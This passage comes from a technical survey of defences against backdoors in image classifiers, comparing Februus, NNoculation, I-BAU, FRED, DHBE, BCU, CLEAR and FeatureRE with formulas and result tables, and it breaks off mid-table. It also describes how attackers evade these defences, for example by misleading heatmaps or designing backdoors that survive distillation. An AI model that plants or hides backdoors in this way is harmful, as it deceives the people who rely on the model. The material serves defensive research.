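| Dataset | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Accuracy on clean images after (%) | Accuracy on triggered images after (%) |
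|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.25 | 90.79 | 90.18 | 90.08 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 0.00 | 96.78 | 95.13 | 96.64 |
| BTSR | 100 | 0.12 | 97.04 | 95.60 | 96.98 |
| VGGFace2 | 100 | 0.00 | 91.86 | 91.79 | 91.78 |

On both sets of road signs, the classifier was more accurate on triggered images than on clean ones, probably because Februus removes part of every image. On a triggered sign, it removes mainly the sticker. A clean sign has no sticker, so the heatmap falls on whatever identifies the sign, and Februus removes that instead.

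Suppose a clean sign shows a speed limit of 30 and the heatmap highlights the digits. Februus cuts them out, leaving the generator with a red ring around a grey box. This is enough to infer that a number belongs there, but not which one, because the ring looks the same for 30 and 80. If the generator paints a convincing 80, the discriminators won't penalize it, because they assess whether an image looks real, not whether it keeps its label. The pixel term penalizes the wrong digits in training but can't supply information that the mask has removed. Doan and colleagues suggest training the generator with labels too, so that it learns to preserve the classification.

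The accuracy losses on clean images in the table are at most 1.65 points, but the tuning rule is designed to keep them below 2. Losses were larger in independent tests. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Februus reduced the ASR of an ordinary backdoor from 100 to 6.6 per cent, but accuracy fell from 92.1 to 84.8 per cent.

In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022) measured much greater damage. For models with no backdoor, accuracy on clean images fell by 33 points on CIFAR-10 and 42 points on GTSRB. They attribute this to removing regions that contain no trigger but are closely tied to the correct class. However, they filled the gaps with a standard routine from the OpenCV image-processing library instead of a trained GAN. Their settings would also have failed the 2 per cent rule by a wide margin, so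 a defender who followed that rule would have removed less, and perhaps left more of the trigger.

These results leave the value of the GAN uncertain. Doan and colleagues report that removing the region without restoring it reduces performance by up to 10 per cent, which shows that some filling helps. They do not compare their GAN with a simpler filling method, and the OpenCV results differ from theirs in too many other ways to provide that comparison.

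### When the trigger is large or hidden from the heatmap

Februus depends on the trigger being confined to one or a few places. On faces, it reduced the ASR of a trigger split into several pieces to 0.32 per cent. When Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note to cover a quarter of a GTSRB image, Februus still reduced the ASR to 1.93 per cent, but accuracy fell to 80.61 per cent because the generator had to reconstruct so much of the image.

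If the attacker blends a pattern over the whole image, cutting out a small region leaves most of the trigger behind. *HaS-Nets* (2020) points out that a cut large enough to remove the whole trigger also removes the picture, leaving the generator nothing to work from. In tests by Do and colleagues, attacks that blended other images over the input still succeeded 93 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 after Februus, even though the cuts lowered clean accuracy by 40 points.

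With blended noise on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell further, to 44 per cent, but the classifier assigned only about 16 per cent of the triggered images to their true class. Most of the images that did not get the attacker's label got another wrong one, so the defense would be little help to a car that has to act on the prediction.

An attacker can also try to hide a small trigger from GradCAM. Doan and colleagues tested this by training backdoored models with an extra penalty on the heatmap of triggered images. Februus still found the trigger when the penalty was weak, and a strong penalty reduced both the model's accuracy and the ASR. They concluded that an attacker would lose too much accuracy and ASR by hiding the trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* contradicts this with an attack that trains the model to produce a misleading explanation whenever the trigger is present, so Februus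 cuts out the wrong region and the trigger reaches the classifier intact. A heatmap is therefore an unreliable basis for a defence when it is computed from weights the attacker has chosen.

Backdoors that work only for certain classes were also harder to block. In a face model where the trigger was meant to work on 50 of the 170 people, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 97.95 to 15.24 per cent. A more aggressive setting would have reduced it further but also lowered accuracy.

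### Collecting triggers from the attacker (NNoculation)

*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that an attacker has to reveal the trigger to use a backdoor. The images sent to a deployed classifier then include real examples of the trigger, but they are difficult to recognise.

The defender first copies the suspect model and retrains the copy on a small set of clean, labelled images and on noisy versions of them, in which random values replace 10 to 60 per cent of the pixels. The defender does this to disturb the backdoor without knowing what the trigger looks like. A higher learning rate moves the weights further from their original values. Veldanda and colleagues try several combinations of learning rate and noise level, discard those that lower clean accuracy by more than 3 points, and keep the one with the highest learning rate, using the noise level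 to break ties.

The defender then runs each image through both the original and the copy, and always returns the copy's prediction. If the two models disagree, the defender also quarantines the image as probably triggered.

Once 200 images are in quarantine, the defender trains a CycleGAN on them and 500 clean images. The CycleGAN learns to make clean images look like quarantined ones, mostly by adding the trigger. The defender applies it to the clean images, keeps their true labels, and patches both models by retraining them on the results. The defender then puts both models back into service, where they can quarantine images with further triggers.

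### Why the translation has to be reversible

The defender has no matching pairs of images, such as the same face with and without the attacker's sunglasses. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only two separate collections of images. A generator *G* translates images from the first collection *X* to the second collection *Y*, another generator *F* translates from *Y* to *X*, and each collection has its own discriminator.

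Adversarial losses alone would not be enough. They require the outputs of *G* to resemble the second collection as a whole, but do not tie any output to its input. *G* could turn a photograph of Anna into one of Ben wearing sunglasses and still satisfy the discriminator. The defender would then label Ben's face as Anna and damage the classifier. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss:

$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1\big]$$

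An image translated by *G* and then back by *F* should match the original. The full objective adds a loss that penalizes any difference, with a weight of 10, to the two adversarial losses. If *G* turned Anna's and Carla's faces into the same image of Ben, *F* could not restore both, and the loss would be high.

The loss does not rule out every mistake. If *G* always swapped Anna and Ben, and *F* always swapped them back, the cycle would reproduce the original images perfectly even though the labels were wrong. In the examples Veldanda and colleagues show, the generator adds the trigger and leaves the rest of the image recognisable. Their accuracy results also suggest that any such label errors were not severe.

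### How much the CycleGAN adds

The table covers seven backdoored models at both stages. In the main tests, one in five incoming images carried the trigger. The combined trigger on CIFAR-10 is a red square with a yellow triangle, and neither shape activates the backdoor alone. The MNIST attack causes each digit to be classified as the next class instead of using a single target class.

| Model and trigger | Clean accuracy before (%) | ASR before (%) | Accuracy after noise (%) | ASR after noise (%) | Accuracy after CycleGAN (%) | ASR after CycleGAN (%) |
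|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixel pattern | 97.76 | 95.91 | 95.30 | 0 | 96.21 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, combined trigger | 87.71 | 99.90 | 83.60 | 4.36 | 84.14 | 2.31 |
| GTSRB, Post-it note | 95.46 | 99.82 | 92.90 | 13.37 | 93.01 | 0 |
| GTSRB, colour filter | 95.08 | 90.06 | 93.26 | 3.28 | 92.30 | 3.24 |
| YouTube Face, sunglasses | 97.89 | 99.98 | 94.18 | 35.22 | 92.03 | 0 |
| YouTube Face, lipstick | 97.19 | 91.51 | 93.99 | 32.34 | 93.15 | 0 |
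| ImageNet, red square | 71.88 | 100 | 69.14 | 43.45 | 68.27 | 0 |

On MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and against the colour filter, most of the defense's effect came from the noise stage, and the CycleGAN changed almost nothing. On the faces and ImageNet, the backdoor survived the noise stage in about a third or more of cases, and the CycleGAN stage then removed it. Veldanda and colleagues also tried recovering the trigger more simply, by subtracting the average clean image from the average quarantined one. This worked for triggers added at a fixed position but poorly for those that moved. These results are better evidence for using a GAN than those for Februus or the earlier trigger generators, although the experiments lack a control that continues the retraining without translated images.

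The repair lowered clean accuracy by an average of 3.5 points across the eight main models, which exclude ImageNet. The largest drop was 5.9 points, for the sunglasses model, which also had only nine clean images per person to train on. With about two per person, the final attack success rate was 33.71 per cent and accuracy fell to 85.58 per cent.

### How many triggered images must arrive

The threshold of 200 applies to all quarantined images, including clean images on which the models disagree. With the sunglasses model, the trigger still works on the copy for 35 per cent of triggered images after the noise stage, so about 65 per cent of them enter quarantine. The two models' clean accuracies differ by 3.7 percentage points, so they disagree on at least 3.7 per cent of clean images.

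If 20 per cent of incoming images carry the trigger, the quarantine fills after roughly 1,250 images, 250 of them triggered. By then, nearly 90 of those 250 attacks will have succeeded. At 4 per cent, the quarantine takes up to about 3,250 images to fill, 130 of them triggered, and fewer than half of the quarantined images may carry the trigger. In the experiments, the final attack success rate on this model dropped almost to zero once the attacker added the trigger to more than 4 per cent of the inputs.

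Veldanda and colleagues argue that an attacker who stays below that level gains little, because few attacks take place. This is reasonable if the attacker wants many errors, but less reassuring for a face recogniser that controls a door, where an intruder may need to succeed only once. An attacker might also fill the quarantine with images that make the models disagree but don't contain the trigger, which the experiments did not cover.

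### What each defence needs and leaves behind

Februus protects the classifier from the first image, but it has to process every image. Processing took between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, well within the 100 milliseconds that Doan and colleagues cite as acceptable for self-driving cars. NNoculation runs a second classifier on every image, which can happen in parallel. Its slowest step is training the CycleGAN, which takes about five hours in the background for each round of repair.

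Februus and NNoculation both need the classifier's weights, Februus to compute the heatmap and NNoculation to retrain the classifier. Later run-time purifiers relax this requirement. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023), for example, needs only the predicted labels. NNoculation also needs labelled clean images, whereas Februus can train its GAN on unlabelled ones.

Because Februus repairs only the images, anyone who copies the classifier without the filter gets a fully backdoored model. NNoculation changes the weights, but its targeted repair covers only triggers that have already appeared. Veldanda and colleagues tested it on a face model with three triggers, where the attacker used lipstick and eyebrow make-up first and sunglasses later. The first round of repair reduced the ASR of both make-up triggers to zero, but the sunglasses still worked 6.67 per cent of the time. A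 second round removed that backdoor too, but only after the attacker had begun to use the sunglasses.

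## Synthesising stand-in data to clean a model (2022–2023)

DeepInspect showed that a defender without clean images can fine-tune the suspect classifier on synthetic ones, but on faces and photographs its model inversion produces pictures that look like noise. Later researchers used generators to produce better substitutes. One group took a GAN trained on public images and searched its output for pictures that the suspect classifier recognises. Another used no images and trained a generator against the classifier.

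### The removal method (I-BAU)

The first group paired its images with an existing removal method, I-BAU. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combined the trigger search and the patching in a single problem:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\; H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

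The inner search looks for a single pattern δ, with a norm of at most *C*, that moves the classifier's predictions away from the correct labels *y_i* on all *n* clean images. The outer step changes the weights θ to restore those labels. I-BAU doesn't need to identify the target class, so it needs one search instead of one per class and can handle several target classes at once.

Simply alternating the two steps gave erratic results, with the ASR varying widely across 20 runs. I-BAU therefore adjusts each weight update to allow for the way the worst pattern shifts as the weights change:

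$$\nabla\psi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta H + \Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_\delta H$$

The first term is the usual gradient for a fixed pattern, and the second is the correction. If the inner search had reached a pattern that no small change could make more damaging, ∇_δ *H* would be zero and the correction would vanish. The correction matters because I-BAU stops the search early to save time. But the formula for ∂δ/∂θ assumes a finished search, so the correction is only approximate.

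With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, I-BAU reduced the ASR of seven attacks from at least 98 per cent to between 3.4 and 18.3 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. When Zeng and colleagues used only 100 images to repair a model backdoored with the Trojan Watermark, the ASR still fell to 4.0 per cent, but accuracy dropped from 84.9 to 76.9 per cent. With 5,000 images, accuracy after the repair was 83.6 per cent.

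### Searching a GAN for usable images (FRED)

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, tried to supply I-BAU with synthetic images. Their team overlaps with I-BAU's and is unrelated to DeepInspect's. Their method, FRED, starts with a GAN trained on public images of the same kind as the private ones. For PubFig, they trained it on CelebA, another set of celebrity faces. They used Chinese road signs for GTSRB, which contains German ones, and STL-10 for CIFAR-10, both sets of photographs. The public images need not show the same people or signs, so the defender only has to know roughly what the classifier is for.

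FRED builds on GMI, a privacy attack that searches the generator's input instead of the pixels. For a class *y*, GMI looks for a code *z* that minimises

$$\ell\big(y,\,f(G(z))\big) - D(G(z))$$

where *f* is the suspect classifier, *G* the generator and *D* the discriminator. The first term is low when the classifier confidently assigns the generated image to class *y*, and the second rewards images that the discriminator scores as real. A search over pixels can end in noise, whereas this one can return only pictures that the generator is able to draw. The discriminator is also a genuine one, trained on real photographs, which DeepInspect and GangSweep lack.

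Chen and colleagues backdoored a road-sign classifier and repaired it with images from a StyleGAN, a more advanced generator. Although the generated signs looked almost perfect, the average ASR after repair was more than ten times as high as after repair with real images, and it varied considerably between runs.

They found two reasons. First, a small pattern could more easily change the classifier's predictions on synthetic images, and I-BAU's search could return such a pattern instead of the trigger. The patterns it found had a norm of 41.4 on real images and 32.2 on GMI's images. Second, training had already reduced the loss on the real images so far that its gradient was close to zero for most of them. The gradients on synthetic images were larger, so fine-tuning on them changed weights that the classifier needed for its ordinary task.

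FRED adds a loss for each problem:

$$L_{\text{dp}} = -\cos\big(f(G(z)),\,f(G(z)+\delta)\big), \qquad L_{\text{mp}} = \big\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(y,\,f_\theta(G(z))\big)\big\rVert_1$$

*L*_dp is lowest, at −1, when adding the perturbation δ leaves the direction of the classifier's output vector unchanged. *L*_mp is the size of the gradient with respect to the classifier's weights, which stay fixed during the search. The full objective is

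$$L = -D(G(z)) + \lambda_{\text{cl}}\,\ell\big(y,f(G(z))\big) + \lambda_{\text{mp}}L_{\text{mp}} + \lambda_{\text{dp}}L_{\text{dp}}$$

with λ_cl at 1,000, λ_dp at 10 and λ_mp at 10 or 100, depending on the dataset.

For each class, FRED starts with a batch of random codes and a shared perturbation δ, initially zero. In each of 4,500 iterations, it makes a trial change to the codes to lower *L*_dp, changes δ to raise *L*_dp on the trial codes, and updates the original codes using the full objective. The GAN stays frozen throughout.

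As published, the algorithm would never change δ. When δ is zero, the two outputs in *L*_dp are identical, their cosine similarity is at its maximum, and the gradient with respect to δ is zero. Presumably, either the code starts from a small random perturbation or rounding errors introduce one.

The two added losses work best together. Cleaning a PubFig model with GMI's images left it with an accuracy of 70.5 per cent and an ASR of 26.1 per cent. Adding both losses raised accuracy to 83.5 per cent and cut the ASR to 2.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues credit *L*_mp with preserving accuracy and *L*_dp with removing the backdoor, but this division was less clear on the PubFig model, where either loss alone brought the ASR below 4 per cent and neither alone raised accuracy by more than two points.

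### Synthetic against real images

The table compares I-BAU repairs that used different images. The figures are percentages averaged over eight attacks on GTSRB, nine on CIFAR-10 and three on PubFig. Each repair used 20 images per class, or 40 on CIFAR-10, except the repair in the last row, which used all the GAN's training images, labelled by the suspect classifier.

| Images used for repair | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB ASR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | PubFig accuracy | PubFig ASR |
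|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | 97.1 | 99.8 | 91.8 | 97.3 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Real training images | 96.6 | 4.5 | 85.0 | 7.1 | 86.0 | 17.0 |
| FRED | 93.0 | 7.1 | 81.0 | 6.1 | 81.7 | 20.3 |
| GMI | 88.1 | 21.9 | 79.1 | 10.4 | 80.0 | 32.7 |
| DeepInspect's inversion | 62.8 | 25.9 | 45.6 | 25.4 | 14.3 | 34.0 |
| Public images | 63.2 | 32.0 | 48.0 | 15.8 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

Chen and colleagues' claim that FRED is on par with real images, or better, is fair for the ASR, but accuracy was about four points lower with FRED on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by nearly eleven points with FRED and almost seven with real images, so most of FRED's loss comes from I-BAU itself, which had only 400 images to work from. The high ASR on PubFig comes from one attack, which blends a pattern into the whole image and still succeeded 44 per cent of the time after repair with real images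 and 52 per cent with FRED's.

FRED's images also worked with Neural Cleanse, another repair method. Across six CIFAR-10 attacks, the average ASR was 14.9 per cent with FRED's images and 16.4 per cent with real ones, and accuracy differed by less than one point. With images from DeepInspect's inversion, the average ASR was 73.7 per cent.

FRED can also supplement a few real images. An optional loss makes the classifier's internal features for the synthetic images more like those for the real ones. On a CIFAR-10 model, I-BAU with one real image per class resulted in 52 per cent accuracy and an ASR of 18 per cent. Adding 20 synthetic images per class raised accuracy to 85 per cent and lowered the ASR to 1 per cent, slightly better than with 20 real images per class. Results on one GTSRB and one PubFig model were similarly good.

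The choice of public images for the GAN made little difference, except with Caltech-256. Against the same CIFAR-10 attack, FRED reduced the ASR to 5 per cent with STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, and to 2 per cent with the more varied Tiny-ImageNet. With Caltech-256, the ASR was still 24 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that its 30,609 images were too few to train the GAN well.

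### Whether the synthetic images contain the trigger

The DeepInspect experiments did not establish whether images synthesised for the target class contain the trigger. If they did, fine-tuning on them would strengthen the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues tested for this on GTSRB models with four attacks. They used FRED to synthesise 100 images per class. They also trained a second classifier to recognise the attacker's trigger, using real and GAN-generated signs with and without the trigger. This classifier made no errors on held-out images and found no triggers in the synthetic ones. The researchers then pushed the synthetic images towards copies of themselves with the trigger added. The classifier still found no triggers, which suggests that the generator could not produce them.

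Only the 100 images for the target class matter for this risk, because an image of any other class would keep its correct label even with a trigger on it, and would help the repair. None of the 100 had a trigger, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Even at that rate, a repair with 20 images per class would include fewer than one harmful image on average, which is reassuring.

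The test is less informative about other patterns that activate the backdoor. The MESA experiments showed that a model can respond to many triggers its attacker never used. A classifier trained on the original trigger might not recognise them. The low ASR after repair is better evidence that any such patterns did little harm.

The result also depends on the GAN's training data. The classifier still detected no triggers in the synthetic images when 1 or 2 per cent of the GAN's training images contained them, and it detected triggers in 2 per cent of the synthetic images when half of the training images did. Even a GAN trained on clean photographs of faces can generate some triggers, because public face photographs include smiles and sunglasses, both of which attackers have used as triggers. The GTSRB test did not include triggers of this kind.

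Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that a GAN at equilibrium, where neither network can gain by changing, does not generate backdoored images. It assumes that such images are clearly separated from real ones, which excludes smiles and sunglasses. It also says very little about a GAN that is only close to equilibrium. If the generator can produce a backdoored image, the proof guarantees only that the GAN is at least this far from equilibrium:

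$$\frac{1-q'}{2}\left(\frac{1}{L\sqrt2}\right)^{p}\frac{e^{-B^2/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)}$$

Here *p* is the length of the code, *L* limits how quickly the image changes with the code, and codes with a norm above *B* give meaningless images. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and *q′* is the share of backdoored images that are not clearly separated. For *p* = 100, *L* = 1, *B* = 10 and *q′* = 0, the distance is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰². No real training run comes that close to equilibrium, so only the experiments support the claim that the images are trigger-free.

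### Imitating the model without its backdoor (DHBE)

FRED still needs suitable public images, but *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses none. It uses a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher is the backdoored classifier, which the student is meant to replace.

Without images, the defender needs another source of inputs on which to compare the two networks. DHBE trains a generator *G* to produce inputs on which the teacher *T* and the student *S* disagree:

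$$L_{\text{dis}} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\lVert T(G(z)) - S(G(z))\rVert_1\big]$$

If the teacher's logits for three classes are 8, 1 and 1 and the student's are 5, 2 and 1, the disagreement is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. The generator is trained to increase this disagreement and the student to reduce it. Once the student matches the teacher on one kind of input, the generator starts producing another. The generated inputs do not resemble the training images, but this does not matter because they only have to reveal where the networks differ.

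A perfect imitation would include the backdoor. DHBE therefore trains a second generator, *G_p*, which produces small patches and places them at random positions on the generated inputs. It looks for patches that change the student's output, while the student learns to ignore them:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S(x) - S(x+G_p(z))\rVert_1\big], \qquad x = G(z')$$

The student minimises *L*_dis + λ*L*_reg, with λ = 0.1. It starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so *L*_dis mainly keeps it from forgetting its task, while *L*_reg removes its response to patches. Yan and colleagues update the student three times for every update of the generators. The whole process takes about six hours on one graphics card.

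DHBE is more like a GAN than DeepInspect or GangSweep are, because its generators are trained against a network that is also learning. However, it has no real samples and no network that judges whether an image looks real.

The table gives average percentages for nine CIFAR-10 backdoors, covering BadNets, a clean-label attack and the Trojan Attack, each with patches of 2×2, 3×3 and 5×5 pixels. Yan and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse and MESA the target class.

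| Method | Clean images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 94.95 | 87.31 |
| Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 90.57 | 14.31 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 2,000 | 90.62 | 3.60 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | 93.43 | 19.66 |
| MESA | 1,000 | 94.19 | 0.27 |
| DHBE | 0 | 94.27 | 1.59 |

DHBE reduced accuracy by less than one point on each of these models. MESA removed slightly more of the backdoor, but it required clean images and knowledge of the target class. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in many classes, DHBE reduced accuracy by 2.0 and 4.2 points in two tests, and the ASR was below 3 per cent in both. On a face recogniser with 100 identities, it reduced accuracy by less than one point, but one trigger still worked 6.5 per cent of the time.

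The second generator is essential. When Yan and colleagues ran the distillation without it on a range of triggers, the student inherited the backdoor, with an average ASR of about 50 per cent and a maximum of 98 per cent.

They also stamped the trigger on each image several times. After repair with Neural Attention Distillation, one copy of a BadNets trigger worked 3.6 per cent of the time on average, but nine copies worked 62.2 per cent of the time. For DHBE, the rates were 0.05 and 1.2 per cent. A model with a low ASR for a single trigger can therefore still contain a weakened backdoor that an attacker can use.

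DHBE's second loss relies on the trigger making only a small total change to an image, and all the tests used square patches, the shape that *G_p* produces. The generated patches did not have to match the trigger's size exactly. A generator of 7×7 patches removed the backdoor for every patch size tested and lowered accuracy by about one point. Yan and colleagues did not test triggers that cover or warp the whole image, which a patch generator may not be able to imitate.

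### Whether real images would do instead

A defender who can train a GAN on public images could also use those images directly. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, did this by distillation without a generator. Their method, BCU, shows unlabelled images to the suspect classifier and trains a student to reproduce its probabilities:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}\,\Vert\,p^{\text{student}}\big), \qquad p[k] = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

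KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and *z_k* is the logit for class *k*. The temperature τ controls how much the less likely classes count. If two logits are 8 and 2, the first class is about 400 times as likely as the second when τ is 1, but only about 7 times as likely when τ is 3. This lets the student learn something even from a picture that belongs to none of the classes.

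The student starts as a copy of the teacher with some weights replaced at random, from 1 per cent in the early layers to 27 per cent in the last blocks. This disrupts the backdoor, and the images contain no triggers that would let the student relearn it.

Pang and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, where the backdoored models averaged 92.7 per cent accuracy and a 97.2 per cent ASR. With 2,500 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, BCU lowered these to 91.6 and 3.7 per cent. I-BAU, with the same number of labelled images, reached 91.2 and 10.5 per cent. With 20,000 varied photographs from ImageNet instead, BCU reached 92.0 and 9.7 per cent. Images of road signs were a poor substitute, lowering accuracy to 82.6 per cent and leaving an ASR of 18.0 per cent.

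Unrelated images worked well against BadNets, leaving an ASR of 3.0 per cent, but less well against attacks that subtly change the whole image. The table compares BCU, using the 20,000 ImageNet photographs, with FRED on the three types of attack that both groups tested on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | FRED accuracy loss (points) | FRED ASR (%) | BCU accuracy loss (points) | BCU ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
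| Input-aware (trigger differs by image) | 9 | 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Blended pattern | 15 | 6 | 0.8 | 11.9 |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 13 | 3 | 1.0 | 22.6 |

FRED removed more of the blended and warping backdoors than BCU but reduced accuracy far more. The two groups trained their own models, used different numbers of images and chose different repair methods, so these differences cannot be attributed to the GAN alone. Running BCU's distillation on FRED's images would help separate the effects, but neither group did this.

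BCU shows that unrelated images can preserve accuracy without a GAN when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Even when Pang and colleagues trained the student only on the teacher's top class for each image, accuracy was 88.8 per cent. In FRED's comparison, using public images without a GAN reduced accuracy to 48 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 5 per cent on PubFig. The drop may be due to how the images were used, since that experiment paired them with I-BAU and the suspect classifier may have assigned few or none of them to some classes.

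A generator is therefore most worth using when the defender has no suitable images, or when the trigger changes the whole image and the defender can accept some loss of accuracy. Against small patch triggers, distillation on unrelated photographs worked nearly as well as DHBE and avoided the difficulty of training two generators.

However, *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) found in experiments with ten attacks that a student can inherit a backdoor from its teacher's outputs, even on unrelated images that contain no trigger. The paper proposes filtering out suspicious inputs during distillation, then searching the student for any backdoor it has acquired and unlearning it. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that distilling on clean data mostly removes conventional backdoors, but that an attacker can design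 one that survives.

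## Triggers that differ from image to image (2021–2025)

DeepInspect, MESA and GangSweep all search for a pattern that a defender can add to an image's pixels. They also assume, to varying degrees, that the trigger is small and works on every image. MESA fixes the trigger's size in advance, and DeepInspect flags a class only if its trigger is unusually small. GangSweep makes a separate mask for each image, but flags a class only if the masks also work on other images. Attacks published from 2020 onwards break these assumptions.

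### Warps, filters and single-image backdoors

The WaNet attack's trigger is a slight, smooth warp of the whole image that people hardly notice. Its effect on the pixels depends on the image. Along the rim of a road sign, some pixels change from red to white, while a patch of plain sky stays the same. No single pattern added to every image can reproduce this. Photo filters also change the whole image, as does BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours too subtly for people to see.

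In the input-aware attack (IAD), each image has its own trigger. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later detection method, reports that the attack's designers tested whether one image's trigger would work on another. GangSweep looks for masks that transfer between images, so this attack should directly undermine its test.

A sample-targeted backdoor has no trigger and makes the model misclassify only the images the attacker picks. These are either one photograph or several photographs of one object, such as a particular car.

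### Looking for pockets (CLEAR)

Zhu, Ning and colleagues, who also developed GangSweep, showed in *CLEAR* (2021) that trigger inversion fails on sample-targeted backdoors, which affect only a few images. They trained several hundred classifiers with such backdoors, and neither Neural Cleanse nor GangSweep detected any of them. Both methods search for a change that moves many images into one class, so they returned patterns like those they find in clean models.

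CLEAR looks for a different sign, a small pocket of one class inside the region for another. If a model has learned to classify one car as a cat but still classifies similar cars correctly, its decision boundary must bend around that car, forming such a pocket.

CLEAR searches for pockets in the network's internal features. It takes the features φ₁, …, φ_k of *k* clean images from a class *s*, with *k* usually 5, and computes their average φ_c. It then adjusts the features by gradient descent to minimise

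$$L=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell\big(s,\,h(\varphi_i)\big)+\ell\big(t,\,h(\varphi_c)\big)+\frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert\varphi_i-\varphi_c\rVert^2$$

where *h* is the rest of the classifier and *t* is a possible target class. The first term keeps the five points in class *s*, the second moves their average into class *t*, and the third keeps them close together. If all five points count as cars but their average counts as a cat, CLEAR has found a pocket. It repeats the search from several random starting points for every pair of classes, and reports a backdoor if more than half of the searches succeed. It uses neither a generator nor a discriminator.

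The search has to start early enough in the network. If only one linear layer remained, the lead of "car" over "cat" at the average of the five points would equal the average of its leads at those points. If "car" scored higher at all five, it would also score higher at their average, so no pocket could exist. In networks with a single dense layer, CLEAR therefore takes the features from before the last convolutional block.

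On CIFAR-10 and a set of car photographs, CLEAR detected 94 to 100 per cent of the backdoored models when the attacker had retrained only the last layer, and 87 to 96 per cent when the attacker had retrained the whole network. On ten ImageNet classes, detection of whole-network attacks fell to 60 per cent for one attack and 80 per cent for another. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often CLEAR flags clean models. Clean models also have curved decision boundaries, so the detection rates alone do not show how useful the test is.

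To repair a model, CLEAR fine-tunes it on clean images and on the central points of the pockets, which it labels with the surrounding class. Since there is no trigger, ASR here means the share of models that still misclassify the attacker's chosen image. On CIFAR-10 and the car photographs, ASR fell from 100 per cent to between 0 and 10 per cent for last-layer attacks, and to between 5 and 40 per cent for whole-network attacks. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left it at 5 to 90 per cent for last-layer attacks and 20 to 100 per cent for whole-network attacks. Clean accuracy changed by at most one point.

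Zhu and colleagues claim that the repair protects over 90 per cent of models against every attack, but the 40 per cent figure contradicts this. They also argue, without having tested it, that an attacker who knows about CLEAR can't avoid creating a pocket.

### Searching the classifier's features (FeatureRE)

Warped images have no pixel pattern in common, but a backdoored classifier assigns them all to the target class, so they must become similar somewhere inside the network. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for this similarity in CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor. In the last convolutional layer, most triggered images produced nearly the same values in a small group of neurons, whatever else the images showed. Fixing these values and leaving the others free defines a flat surface in the feature space, which Wang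 and colleagues call a hyperplane.

Their method, FeatureRE, splits the classifier into a part *g* that computes the features and a part *h* that turns them into a prediction. A generator *G* changes each clean image *x*, and a mask *m* selects the neurons that might belong to the backdoor. For a candidate class *y_t*, FeatureRE solves

$$\min_{G,\,m}\;\ell\Big(y_t,\;h\big((1-m)\odot g(x)+m\odot p\big)\Big),\qquad p=\operatorname{mean}\big(m\odot g(G(x))\big)$$

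subject to

$$\lVert G(x)-x\rVert\le\tau_1,\qquad \operatorname{std}\big(m\odot g(G(x))\big)\le\tau_2,\qquad \lVert m\rVert\le\tau_3$$

Here *p* holds the average values of the selected neurons on the changed images. Suppose the mask selects one neuron whose value is about 7 on the changed images and 0.5 on a clean photograph of a cat. Replacing the 0.5 with 7 and leaving everything else unchanged should make the classifier output the target class.

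The three limits keep the changed images close to the originals, make the selected neurons behave alike on all of them, and restrict the mask to about 5 per cent of the features. Together they replace the assumption that the trigger is a small, fixed patch, although it must still be a fairly small change overall.

FeatureRE's generator is a U-Net, a network that takes an image and returns another of the same size. It can bend or recolour a picture, which an added patch can't do. FeatureRE has no discriminator, and the frozen classifier provides all the feedback. FeatureRE flags a class if replacing the selected features moves more than 80 per cent of images into it. This test does not compare classes, so it avoids the weakness that median-based tests have when an attacker infects many classes.

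Wang and colleagues compared FeatureRE with DeepInspect on CIFAR-10, using 20 backdoored models for each attack. The table shows how many each method detected.

| Trigger | DeepInspect | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
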